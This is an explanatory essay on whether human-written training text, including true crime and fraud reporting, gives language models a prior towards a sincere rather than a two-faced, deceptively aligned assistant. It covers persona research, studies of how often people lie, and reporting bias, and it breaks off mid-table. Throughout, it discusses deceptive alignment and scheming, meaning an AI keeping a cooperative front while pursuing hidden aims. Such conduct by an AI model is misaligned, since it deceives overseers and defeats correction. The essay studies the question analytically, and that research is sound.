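# Non-fiction about liars and its effect on a language model's picture of honesty

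## Why everyday text is thought to favour a sincere assistant

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, and AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models. The models learn mostly from documents that people wrote. Some people argue that, because most people mean most of what they write, a model that learns human character from this writing should more readily play an honest assistant than a secretly disloyal one. The argument matters to anyone who worries that a future system might behave well only while its makers are watching. But it depends on what human writing contains, and factual genres such as true crime, espionage history, fraud reporting and court records contain a great many liars.

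### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model slightly, and this repeats over trillions of fragments. No one labels which documents are true or which speakers are decent.

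A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that a Claude model completed after pretraining alone. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has been seeking the same job for months without telling her, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. To continue a story like that, the model has to represent what Linda believes, what David wants and what he is hiding from her. Researchers use the word "persona" for a real or fictional character whose speech and conduct a model can predict and imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the set of traits, values and habits of style that persist across everything one speaker writes, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour.

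A model at this stage will continue a threat as readily as a recipe. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, has the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjusts the model to make helpful and accurate lines more likely. Some of this training gives the model examples to copy, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well.

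Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hold that a pretrained model can already simulate a vast range of characters. They think the model still works by simulating characters after post-training, which selects and refines one of those characters. They call this the persona selection model and credit the idea to earlier writers.

### The five premises

The argument about honesty compares a sincere character, whose statements and visible conduct express its actual beliefs and aims, with a two-faced one, which keeps up a cooperative front over time while pursuing hidden aims. Telling an occasional lie is not enough to make a character two-faced. Safety researchers worry most about a version of two-facedness called deceptive alignment. *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* defines this as a model in training reasoning that it should produce particular outputs so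 that training will not change it in ways it does not want. An AI that knowingly misleads a customer is deceptive without meeting that definition.

The case for expecting sincerity then runs as follows.

1. Models learn characters from text.
2. Post-training selects one of those characters and refines it.
3. Most speakers in everyday text are sincere.
4. A two-faced character takes more to specify, because it needs a second set of aims and a rule for when to hide them.
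5. Both characters can behave identically during post-training, so the evidence from post-training barely separates them.

If all five hold, the sincere assistant has a head start, the sincerity advantage, and keeps it. The reasoning is Bayesian, and one line states it:

odds after post-training = prior odds × (probability of the observed behaviour if sincere ÷ probability of the same behaviour if two-faced)

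The prior odds are how much more likely one kind of character is than the other before any evidence from post-training. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the sincere assistant starts out fifty times more likely. If both characters would always give the approved answer, the fraction in parentheses equals 1 and the odds stay at fifty to one.

### Does the assistant come out of a crowd?

The claim that models learn characters from text has the firmest support. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive saved versions. They had each version write as an evil person and as a harmless one, averaged the model's internal activity in each case, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "persona vector", and adding it to the model's activity makes the trait stronger. Usable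 vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from those early versions still steered the finished assistant. Post-training mostly turned the traits down rather than wiping them out and building new ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that post-training weakens the influence of pretraining data on an assistant's conduct but does not remove it.

However, the four traits in the OLMo study were evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, so it did not cover two-facedness. The sample evil character is openly villainous and recommends keeping the cash when someone asks about a neighbour's lost wallet. A character who keeps up a false front is harder to represent, and the study does not show when, or whether, a model forms a single direction for this kind of character.

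Selection is more disputed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view on which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than adopting one speaker whole. If so, the odds of selection apply to traits more than to people, and an assistant could get its manner with users from one source and its conduct under pressure from another. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after extra training on stories about humans, assistants picked up arbitrary quirks from the characters who resembled them, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. No stock character in the pretraining corpus has that habit, so selection from existing characters cannot be the whole explanation.

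A deeper doubt is whether the agency lies in the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without settling on one. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like a neutral operating system with no aims, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character it runs. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple router that switches among personas.

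Their router example complicates the claim that everyday text favours a sincere assistant. A developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, as a liar. It could equally learn to play an honest Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case the user wrongly concludes that the model knows nothing about the Olympics, although no character has lied, because Bob really does not know and Alice is never asked. A corpus containing only honest people would supply both characters.

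Some evidence counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. In the model's completions, the coin picked the liked task 88 per cent of the time and the disliked one 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants of the test, the model from before post-training mostly showed no such bias. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. This could mean that the model has acquired preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the model writes.

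### Commoner in text, simpler to describe

The premise about everyday speakers seems like common sense. The explainer *LLMs roleplay characters* illustrates pretraining with a review of a moisturiser the writer has used for six weeks, and most people who review moisturiser have no reason to lie. Researchers can measure how often people lie, but that is a separate question from how often text shows them lying.

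Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, the fullest recent defence of pretraining as a source of good conduct, argues that human writing is full of norms: a promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse acknowledges a standard and explains a failure to meet it. A model that predicts such writing well absorbs these relations, and post-training then selects within this "normative prior". The essay concedes that models inherit "all of us", including corner-cutting and concealment. It also considers the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not therefore a saint, and replies that the actor has at least absorbed the structure that post-training works on. This argument does not require most speakers to be honest. A newspaper report of an embezzler's sentencing teaches a model both that embezzlement is wrong and how an embezzler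 talks to auditors.

Frequency and simplicity are separate grounds for expecting one character over another, though writers on the subject often conflate them. If one relevant speaker in 200 is two-faced, frequency gives odds of 199 to 1 against a two-faced character, however long a description either character would need. Simplicity depends on the length of that description. Under the standard mathematical version, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a character that takes ten more digits to specify is 1,024 times less likely, whatever the corpus contains. The two measures can favour different characters. A character who answers "no" to every question is extremely simple but almost absent from literature, whereas Sherlock Holmes is intricate and appears often in the corpus.

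Real models follow neither rule exactly. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* explains why with an imaginary market in which traders bet on the next piece of text. Before training, simple traders hold most of the money. During pretraining, the money moves to traders that predict the corpus well, many of which are complicated. A pretrained model therefore leans towards patterns that helped predict its corpus, including complicated ones.

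Non-fiction about liars may weaken the premise that a two-faced character takes more to specify than a sincere one. The premise holds when starting from nothing, because somebody has to supply the hidden aims, a picture of what the overseers hope to see, and the rule for switching between them. But a model that has read thousands of accounts of double agents may need little more than a pointer to "double agent", so frequent description can make a character simpler to specify. The OLMo study shows how hard it is to separate frequency from simplicity in practice. It attributes the order in which traits emerged to both prevalence and behavioural simplicity. Evil, which it calls shallow and ubiquitous online, levelled off after about 12 billion fragments of text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

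Counting sincere and deceptive speakers also leaves out how they group together. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small models on arithmetic by four imaginary agents. In one dataset, two agents used the correct meaning of every operation at least 80 per cent of the time, and the other two did so at most 20 per cent of the time. In a second dataset, each agent was reliable on a different set of operations, so none was truthful in general. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether its next answer would be true, and it did so more easily when the truthful agents formed a group. Truth in that study means agreement with the facts, and a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory says false things, so the result applies to sincerity only by analogy. The analogy is discouraging, because a competent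 deceiver's writing resembles a sincere speaker's until the deceiver is exposed, which gives a model fewer shared features to group by.

Some theorists dispute that simplicity favours sincerity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the main considerations. One general long-term aim can motivate good behaviour in every training situation, since behaving well is how the system gets into use, and a model might need fewer parameters to hold that aim than to hold a separate disposition for each situation. Many different long-term aims would also lead to the same scheming, which makes it more likely that a model ends up with one of them. Speed favours sincerity, because a schemer has to work out afresh why good behaviour serves its purpose, and a system with no hidden purpose can skip that step. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The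 claim that sincerity is simpler is about the whole character, cover story included, while arguments for scheming are often about the goal alone, and a crude goal can be shorter to specify than a decent person's values.

### What post-training can tell apart

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses a simple example to show that different rules can produce identical behaviour in training. A network learns to sort objects into two classes that differ in both colour and shape. When the experimenter swaps the colours, the network still sorts by colour. A rule based on shape would have scored just as well in training, so only the network's built-in biases decided which rule it learned. Training behaviour can also leave motives unclear. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use,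 depending on the motive behind it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* adds that knowing which persona post-training selected may not tell us its intentions.

The prior odds survive training, though, only if the two assistants explain the observed answers almost equally well. Take the invented odds of fifty to one in favour of the sincere assistant again, and suppose that a flaw in the scoring makes each observed answer just 0.1 per cent likelier from the two-faced one. If training episodes count as independent evidence, about 3,900 of them bring the odds to even. If the two-faced assistant's mistakes instead make each answer 0.1 per cent likelier from the sincere one, the odds in the sincere one's favour grow at the same rate. The first case is a concern because, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, selection works against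 the motives that developers intended wherever disobeying instructions earns a higher score. According to the same analysis, however, training is far from exhaustive and models never try many of the tricks that would raise their scores, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining gave them.

In an experimental result known as emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues count this in favour of their theory, since a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. A critic replied that most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know better, so the model should have become incompetent rather than malicious. The response was that the insecure code in the examples looked deliberate. Whichever side is right, training on a narrow set of examples was enough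 to overturn any prior that favoured a well-meaning character.

Heavy reinforcement learning is the most common reason for expecting pretraining to matter less. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, argues that a small amount of reinforcement learning draws out an existing persona, while a large amount on long tasks, such as running a business, is likely to create a coherent agent with its own goals. Early in 2024, its author put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 per cent from pretraining alone, 10 to 15 per cent from misaligned personas and 20 to 25 per cent from long-task reinforcement learning. The author has since lowered the pretraining estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent, but still worries most about long tasks. The essay also argues that as models grow more capable, training may favour the model's guess at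 how a real superintelligent AI would behave, and the honesty of people who write product reviews has little bearing on that guess.

Marks and colleagues did not find that their model became a less useful guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could plausibly become much less useful. In a reply under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a commenter argues that training on long tasks will not be enough to escape "the huge size of the goodness target in the prior". The commenter is describing the sincerity advantage and assumes that the target is large, though its size depends on the corpus.

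### An argument that counts no one

Another argument also holds that pretraining makes deceptive alignment unlikely, but it doesn't rely on how many honest people there are. Cosmos Institute lists it as related to its own view. On this argument, a deceptively aligned model must have four things: goals, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what its trainers want, and an awareness that it is in training. Whether the model becomes deceptive depends on the order in which it acquires them. Pretraining gives it a good understanding of concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, but no reason to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. When post-training begins, the quickest way for the model to improve its score is to aim at what the trainers want, because it already has the concept. If the model picks up a slightly different goal,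 that goal will conflict with what the trainers want on some training examples, and training will correct it before the model has either the foresight or the motive to hide it. Proponents put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1 per cent.

According to this argument, training separates the sincere assistant from the would-be deceiver early, while the deceiver is still too short-sighted to deceive. This contradicts the premise that the evidence barely separates the two. The argument requires the corpus to explain what honesty is, and books about swindlers may do that rather well. It is weakest on timing. It depends partly on ordinary text giving a model little occasion to learn that it is a model, but newer corpora contain a great deal of writing about AI assistants, as Marks and colleagues note. Developers also have commercial reasons to train deliberately for long-term goals. Proponents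 reply that developers will do so late, once the model has the right aim.

### The trouble with factual writing about people

The sincerity advantage depends on the make-up of the corpus. It needs sincere characters to be more common in text, which seems plausible because of text in which the writer is the only character present, such as reviews, recipes and answers on repair forums. But a model can best learn what a two-faced character is like from text that follows people over time and reports what they wanted, what they told others and what they did. Writers and publishers choose the subjects of such text, and they seldom choose someone who was uneventfully honest for years over a treasurer who robbed a charity or an officer who sold secrets for a decade while colleagues thought well of him. These accounts are true, so nobody can dismiss them as fiction. They also spell out the hidden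 aims and rules of concealment that were supposed to make a two-faced character hard to specify. The objection is that much factual writing about people is about liars, so a model that learns human character from it may start with a much smaller lean towards sincerity than everyday text would suggest.

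## How often people lie and how often text says so

Judging that objection requires a rough idea of how often people deceive each other and how often writers record it. Psychologists have studied lying in daily life since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to count their own lies. Computer scientists have compared how often other things, such as murder and punctuality, appear in text with how often they happen, and their explanations for the difference apply to honesty too.

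### Counting lies

The best-known figures come from diaries. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had 77 American college students and 70 people from the local community keep records for a week. Participants logged every social interaction of ten minutes or more, and every lie, however short the conversation. Any intentional attempt to mislead someone counted as a lie, except answering "fine" to a perfunctory "How are you?" Students averaged 1.96 lies a day, or about one for every three interactions, and community members averaged 0.97, or about one for every five. Most of the lies were minor. In about a quarter of them, the liar pretended to feel more warmly than they did, as when a participant called someone's muffins the best ever.

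The lies behind these averages are spread very unevenly across people. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) report an online survey that asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers. The mean was 1.65, in line with the diaries. But 59.9 per cent of respondents reported no lies at all, and 5.3 per cent of respondents told half of all the lies, nearly 16 each.

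UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024) summarises a later and much longer study by the university's Tony Docan-Morgan and colleagues. Over 91 consecutive days, 632 participants reported 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Three-quarters of them told between zero and two a day, while the top 1 per cent averaged 17. Lies made up 7 per cent of total communication, and participants classed 88.6 per cent of them as little white lies. The other 11.4 per cent were big lies, or about 0.8 per cent of communication. A big lie did not have to be especially serious, since the example given is telling someone "I love you" without meaning it. A fifth of all the lies were jokes or pranks.

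The lopsided pattern holds in other countries. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 37.4 per cent of participants reported no lies in the past day, and 11.1 per cent told 59.3 per cent of all the lies. Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, reanalysed a survey of 2,980 British adults, who reported on average 1.66 white lies and 0.41 big lies a day. They also proposed a way to separate prolific liars from everyone else. If lying were a rare event that occurred at the same rate in everyone, the variance of the daily counts would equal their mean. In the British data it was about six times the mean. Serota and Levine removed the most frequent liars step by step until the variance matched the mean. This excluded everyone who told five or more lies a day, 9.7 per cent of the sample. The procedure would find a cut-off in almost any distribution with a long tail, so it does not establish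 that prolific liars are a distinct kind of person.

In the newest diary study, *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions*, Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra (2026) asked 30 Romanians, 27 of them women, to describe both true and false things they had said over two weeks. The participants supplied 1,305 pieces of information, 223 of them lies. That proportion is not a rate of lying, because participants were asked about deception after every interaction and had to give only an example or so. But 191 of the 223 lies came from exchanges in which the same person had also said something true, and this mixing makes a liar's words hard to tell from anyone else's.

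### What the counts can bear

All of these figures rest on people's own reports, and Scientific American questions whether liars can be trusted to tell the truth about lying. Serota and Levine describe a Dutch study that offers some reassurance. Some survey respondents later rolled a die under a cup and reported the result, with money at stake and no one able to check. Those who had admitted to more lies also reported higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39. People who admit to lying more thus seem to cheat more, but the experiment cannot show whether everyone under-reports their lies.

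The samples also have weaknesses. The diarists were students and local volunteers, and the American survey used a commercial opt-in panel with a response rate of about 20 per cent. A one-day survey also makes people look more honest than they are, because someone who lies twice a week will usually report no lies that day. In the 1996 diaries, about 95 per cent of participants told at least one lie during the week. The lies-per-interaction figures, however, make lying look more common than it was. Serota and colleagues object that the diaries recorded all lies but only the longer interactions, so a two-minute chat was counted only if it contained a lie.

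A larger problem for the argument about AI assistants is that these studies count lies, not two-faced people. Someone who praises bad muffins is not two-faced. Prolific liars come closer, and Oakland University, where Serota works, reports that the British ones told almost three big lies a day, compared with one a week for everyday liars. But people can lie often without a hidden plan. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who rated themselves good at deception reported mostly inconsequential lies. Conversely, a bookkeeper who has been stealing for ten years may say nothing false on most days, and would report no lies on those days. The surveys support the claim that most speech is sincere, but they do not measure how many people are two-faced.

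### Why people believe each other

Timothy Levine, a co-author of several of these studies, draws on their findings in his truth-default theory of communication. According to Levine, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. Because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, this belief is right most of the time, though people are occasionally deceived. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world without this default, where checking every piece of information would be an unthinkable burden.

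Across many experiments, people correctly judge whether a speaker is lying only about 54 per cent of the time, according to the review that Serota and Levine cite. The theory helps explain how people still get by outside the laboratory. A trusting listener's accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are lies. Someone who believes everything will be right 93 per cent of the time if 7 per cent of messages are lies, but only 50 per cent of the time in an experiment where half of them are.

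A language model that learned only from ordinary speech would presumably pick up a similar default, which is roughly the sincerity advantage. But truth-default theory also holds that people tell the truth until it conflicts with their goals. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* therefore advises investigators to establish how common lying is in each setting before judging anyone. The rates vary widely. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants tell actual lies in 28 to 75 per cent of job interviews. Writing about situations where someone had a strong reason to lie will contain far more deceit than the daily average, even if it reports every case accurately.

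### Murder, hugs and punctuality

How often something happens is a poor guide to how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this gap reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They were concerned with programs that gathered general knowledge by reading, on the assumption that a frequently repeated claim was probably true. In one cautionary tale, Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in the database were famous.

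To show the size of the problem, they counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If phrase counts matched how often things happen, murder would be nearly five times as common as hugging, and people would be late fifteen times as often as they are on time. The counts are crude, since "was late" also occurs in sentences like "it was late when we got home", which has nothing to do with punctuality. But even with better-chosen phrases, the counts for murder and breathing would not reflect how often each happens.

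For most events nobody knows the true rate, so the size of the distortion is a guess. Transport is an exception because governments count crashes. The United States recorded 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The text was not limited to one country or year, so neither figure means much alone, but their ratio, about 2,700 to 1, suggests how large the bias can be when one kind of event interests readers far more than another.

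Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe. The second is that people prefer to talk about what interests them. From these they derive several more specific hypotheses:

- The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a man with one leg, not a man with two.
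- People report things they value even when these are unsurprising, such as the homes lost in a forest fire.
- They pass over unusual things that do not matter, such as a scratch on somebody's arm.
- The bias varies with genre, so sports pages over-report matches and other publications over-report other things.
- Some basic knowledge hardly ever appears, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once.

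The bias can also favour good news. "Won the race" occurred 66,011 times in the same text, and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners.

### Honest dealing as the unstated background

Gordon and Van Durme did not count lies or honest acts, so applying their work to honesty is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because people expect honest dealing and therefore leave it out. Hardly anyone writes that a colleague claimed the correct travel expenses, but people do talk about a colleague who claimed for a year of invented train journeys.

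Writers do convey expected facts indirectly, and Gordon and Van Durme list the constructions they use. Some sentences presuppose an expected fact. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "she handed over a twenty and waited for her change" presupposes that the cashier is honest. Other sentences report a disappointed expectation. "He had signed off the accounts himself, but the money wasn't there" implies that signed accounts usually match the bank balance. Even a story about a swindler is full of such clues, since the swindle works only because the victims are used to honest people.

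Explicit praise of honesty can mislead readers into thinking dishonesty is common. Calling a pencil blue suggests that pencils are not always blue, and recommending "an honest mechanic" suggests that other mechanics are not honest. A corpus search for the word "honest" would find it clustered around trades and professions that people distrust.

The hypotheses about value and triviality also imply that text may under-report lying as a whole while over-reporting two-faced people, who are the ones that matter for the sincerity advantage. White lies make up almost 90 per cent of lies, and nearly all of them are too trivial to write down. The lies that people do write about tend to be those that lost somebody money or ended a marriage or career, and many such lies take planning and months of upkeep. Similarly, the honest people who get written about are often those whose honesty was surprising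 or required a sacrifice, such as someone who returns a wallet full of cash.

A simple formula shows how the bias changes the balance between honest and dishonest characters:

odds in text = odds in life × (chance that an honest case gets written up ÷ chance that a dishonest one does)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one charity treasurer in 200 steals, and that a thief is 200 times as likely as an honest treasurer to be the subject of an article. About half of the articles about treasurers will then be about thieves. Plane crashes are overreported relative to safe flights by a much larger factor, but a crash can kill hundreds of people, while most thefts from charities are local news at best. The real factor will differ between genres, and for crime reporting it depends on what editors consider news.

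### Speech that nobody has to report

Unlike breathing, which gets into text only when somebody describes it, honesty gets in whenever an honest person writes something. A forum answer that explains how to stop a tap dripping is itself an honest act, even if it never mentions honesty. The same goes for a bus timetable, a recipe or a letter of complaint about a late parcel. Counting how often text mentions truth-telling therefore misses most of the truth-telling in it.

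Reporting bias affects which people writers choose to describe, but it has much less effect on the writers themselves, who supply a large part of what a model reads. This is the strongest reason not to dismiss the sincerity advantage because of reporting bias. If writers lie about as often as people do in conversation, more than nine in ten of their messages are sincere. Writing does not seem to make people much less honest. A World Economic Forum article (2021) concludes that lying rates differ little between media and that a person's own tendency to lie matters more. A small study described by Serota and colleagues found that people lied most often on the telephone and least often in email.

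This reply is limited because none of these studies sampled the web. Their participants lied mostly to friends and family, often to spare feelings or avoid company, and those motives are weaker for someone writing to strangers. Other motives are stronger on the web, which includes advertising, paid reviews, and job and dating profiles. Diaries of student conversations can't show how these differences balance out.

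It is also unclear how much a model learns about character from a sincere message. A kettle review does not show whether the reviewer believes it, and a paid reviewer could have written the same sentences. An account of a fraud describes both what the fraudster said and what the fraudster knew. There may well be far more sincere speakers than described liars in the corpus, but a model may still learn more per page about the liars. The effect on its picture of honesty then depends largely on how it weighs a speaker's own words against a narrator's description of someone else.

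### Whether models see through the bias

A language model might learn what normally happens from the presuppositions and disappointed expectations in its training text, not only from word counts. Early tests were discouraging. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) had three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, fill the gap in sentences such as "The person is ___". It compared the models' scores for various actions with published statistics on how often Americans do or undergo those things in a lifetime.

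The models gave some weight to every action, including ones that raw phrase counts missed, and made better estimates for blinking and eating. Overall, however, their estimates were further from reality than the counts. On a standard measure of mismatch, where zero means perfect agreement, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08 and the other two models 3.77. The models overestimated how often people die, and RoBERTa, which had trained on web text, overestimated murder and arrest. When prompted for the consequence of a parking ticket, GPT-2 produced continuations in which the driver was under arrest. Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias towards rare and newsworthy events. They acknowledge that a model's score for a word is not really an estimate of frequency, and few people would finish "The person is" with "breathing".

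Larger models did better at naming the typical colours of objects. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because they rarely need to mention the usual colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour most often paired with the object in books was right 43.9 per cent of the time. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82.3 per cent of the time and the largest version of Google's PaLM 80.8 per cent. Larger PaLM models gave answers closer to human judgements and slightly further from the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues warn against generalising from colour. They also point out that the models may have found the answers in longer passages, or learned that a question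 about "most" bananas calls for the usual colour.

Honesty is a harder case than bananas, because a dishonest treasurer is unlikely but possible. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) used 1,215 pairs of sentences to test how well models handle the difference between impossible and unlikely events. The models almost always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" as more probable than "The laptop bought the teacher". They preferred "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny" less consistently, though still more often than chance. Kauf and colleagues list reporting bias among the obstacles to learning from text how likely events are.

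In the most recent direct test, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues studied models that handle images as well as text. They looked at what people leave out of captions: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what came before or after. They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a web collection of some two billion images, contained usable information about spatial position. They then compared 32 versions of one type of model that varied in size and amount of training data. Scaling up did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and barely improved the handling of negation. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

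Kamath and colleagues found that annotators given ordinary instructions said what was absent from the picture in 2 captions out of 100, compared with 52 out of 100 when the instructions asked for it. Requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention. Captions written by a language model had the same gaps as human ones, which matters because developers now train on a good deal of machine-written text. If this result carries over to honesty, a larger corpus would not correct the shortage of uneventfully honest people in it, and somebody would have to write about them on purpose. The comparison is loose, since omitting a detail from a caption differs from over-reporting a crime. Commercial models with undisclosed training data also did far better than open ones. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 per cent on spatial questions, though only 64.7 per cent on negation.

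Newer text models have learned many things that people rarely state, but they do not always use them. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models everyday problems in which prominent but irrelevant details, such as numbers, distracted from an unstated requirement. In the title's example, the requirement is that the car has to be at the car wash too. The irrelevant details often misled the models, which tended to do worse the more numbers a problem contained. When the researchers removed the misleading framing, the same models could often supply the common sense they had failed to use.

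That gap between what a model knows and what it uses in writing may matter more for the sincerity advantage than its score on any knowledge test. A model could answer correctly that nearly all treasurers are honest and still make the treasurer a thief when it writes a newspaper article about one. If most long articles about treasurers concern thieves, pretraining rewards the model for expecting a thief. Gordon and Van Durme make a related point about software that analyses grammar, which needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in sentences, not how often cats meow.

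None of these tests covered honesty. Researchers could test it directly by having a pretrained model continue several thousand neutral openings about treasurers, nurses and clerks, in the style of a news report, a forum post and a biography, and counting how many of the characters deceive someone. They would then ask the same model to estimate how common such people are in real life. If deceivers were much more common in the continuations than in the estimates, the model would have learned the true rate, but the characters it writes would not reflect it.

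## True crime and crime news select the unusual case

A newspaper editor runs a story about a treasurer who stole because the editor thinks readers will care, and crime writers choose their cases the same way. These choices determine which criminals appear in a model's training data. They also determine how much crime writing is about deceit, which is less than one might expect.

True crime is non-fiction that recounts a real crime at length. Wyant and Steinberg (2023), in *How True Are True Crime Podcasts?*, identify it by its shared themes: a factual narrative, a concern with justice and a forensic investigation. Routine crime reporting is much briefer. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, examined six American daily newspapers from March 2014. Crime stories averaged 317 words in the Detroit Free Press and 192 in the Courier-Post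 of Camden, New Jersey. A 192-word story has room for the charge, the street and a sentence from the police, but not for anyone's private aims, which a true-crime book may explore for 300 pages. Newspapers therefore cover many criminals but reveal little about their character, which true crime describes in detail for only a few.

### How a few cases become a lot of text

An offence can drop out of the record at several points. Nobody may ever notice a well-faked expense claim, and many victims of crime never tell the police. The police then choose what to announce, and journalists rely on them heavily. In the six newspapers, 65 per cent of crime stories had a single source, and law officers were by far the most common source. An editor decides whether the case is worth printing. If it goes to trial, the paper may cover it repeatedly, as The Flint Journal did when it gave eight of its eleven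 court stories that month to a murder trial.

Most cases get only brief news coverage. A few also get a book, a documentary, several podcasts, an encyclopedia entry and years of forum arguments about whether the jury got it right. In a made-up example, 999 of 1,000 murders each get one 300-word news story, and the other gets a 100,000-word book and ten podcast transcripts of 10,000 words each. That one murder accounts for 40 per cent of the words written about all 1,000.

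Podcasts have become a large part of this retelling. The boom began with *Serial*, which reinvestigated the 1999 murder of Hae Min Lee in 2014. Clark University's *Challenge. Change. Podcast* cites a Pew Research Center finding that true crime is the most common topic among top-ranked American podcasts. Podcasts reach a corpus only as transcripts or through what people write about them.

A case is more likely to be retold if it leaves something to argue about. Reason's *True Crime Distorts the Truth about Crime* describes the 2007 killing of Meredith Kercher, a British student in Perugia, as the sort of murder that makes headlines and then fades because it holds no mystery. But Italian prosecutors charged her flatmate Amanda Knox and Knox's boyfriend, the courts did not finally clear them until 2015, and writers and film-makers have kept retelling the case ever since.

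### What editors print and readers click

Journalists find it hard to explain what makes something news, so researchers infer it from what newspapers print. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) read 711 lead stories published in ten British newspapers in November 2014 and recorded which of ten qualities each story had, allowing more than one per story. Bad news was the most common, with 442 stories (62 per cent), followed by surprise, with 345. Only 137 stories contained good news. There were 221 follow-ups to subjects already in the news, which gives some idea of how often editors prefer a familiar case to a new one. Both researchers had worked as journalists, and they acknowledge that the coding involved judgement.

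Deceit is not among the ten qualities or the fifteen that Harcup and O'Neill propose to replace them. A story about a dishonest treasurer qualifies as bad news and as a surprise, but so does a story about a stabbing or a flood. Editors who choose by these standards will print many stories about liars without looking for them.

Readers also contribute to this selection, but only slightly. Upworthy, a viral-story website, used to test different headlines for the same story by counting clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 12,448 of 22,743 such experiments that met its criteria. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The average rate was 1.39 per cent, so a word like "awful" added about three clicks for every 10,000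 times the headline appeared. The experiments varied only the headline, so they don't measure how strongly readers prefer a story about a murder to one about a school fête. They also come from one website, where positive words were slightly more common than negative ones.

### Crime coverage against crime figures

Dailey and Wenger compared the number of stories about each kind of crime with the FBI's count of those crimes, scaled to one month. These are the results for the three largest cities.

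| Crime | Detroit: stories / crimes | El Paso: stories / crimes | Indianapolis: stories / crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
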